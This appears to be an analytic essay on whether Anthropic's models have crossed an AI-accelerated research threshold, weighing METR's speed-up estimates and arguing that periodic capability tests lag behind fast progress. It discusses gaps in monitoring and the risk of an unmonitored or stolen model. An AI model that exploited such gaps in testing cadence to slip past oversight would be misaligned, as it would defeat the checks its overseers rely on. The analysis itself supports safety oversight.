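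On 9 November the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. The card assesses one model, while the filing rests on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and on what the company expects from future models.

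Whether the speed-up exceeds 2 is better answered with a probability than with a yes or no. Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the total speed-up exceeds 2. AI accounts for 80% of the gain, so the total would have to exceed 2.25 for AI's contribution alone to exceed 2, and the chance of that is about 20%. A company that acts on a 20% chance will sometimes act early, but that is a better mistake than waiting for proof and usually acting late, because safeguards take time to build and a stolen or unmonitored model cannot be taken back. Anthropic's decision to rely on forecasts is a step toward acting early.

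### Can periodic tests come in time?

Testing at intervals works only if a company moves from "safe" to "dangerous" slowly enough for a test to catch it in between. Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, a company would reach the dangerous level one year after crossing the threshold. At double that pace it has six months to respond, and at triple the pace it has four. METR's work inside Anthropic took more than two and a half months, not including any time needed to act on the result.

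This delay was evident in 2026, when METR published its review of the July models sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. In the meantime, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more models, one in August or September and another in September or October. So although the review was careful, it described systems that the company had already moved past.

Experts did not foresee this acceleration well, so forecasts may not make up for slow measurement. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR now sees no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

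Assuming a slow approach is least safe when the capability profile is jagged, because the pace can jump between two checks when a new model acquires the last missing skill. Tests would give more warning if they tracked the parts of training that still need people and recorded how often a model completes each one without help. METR's table of redactions suggests that Anthropic has some of this information, since Anthropic's redactions include details of bottlenecks.
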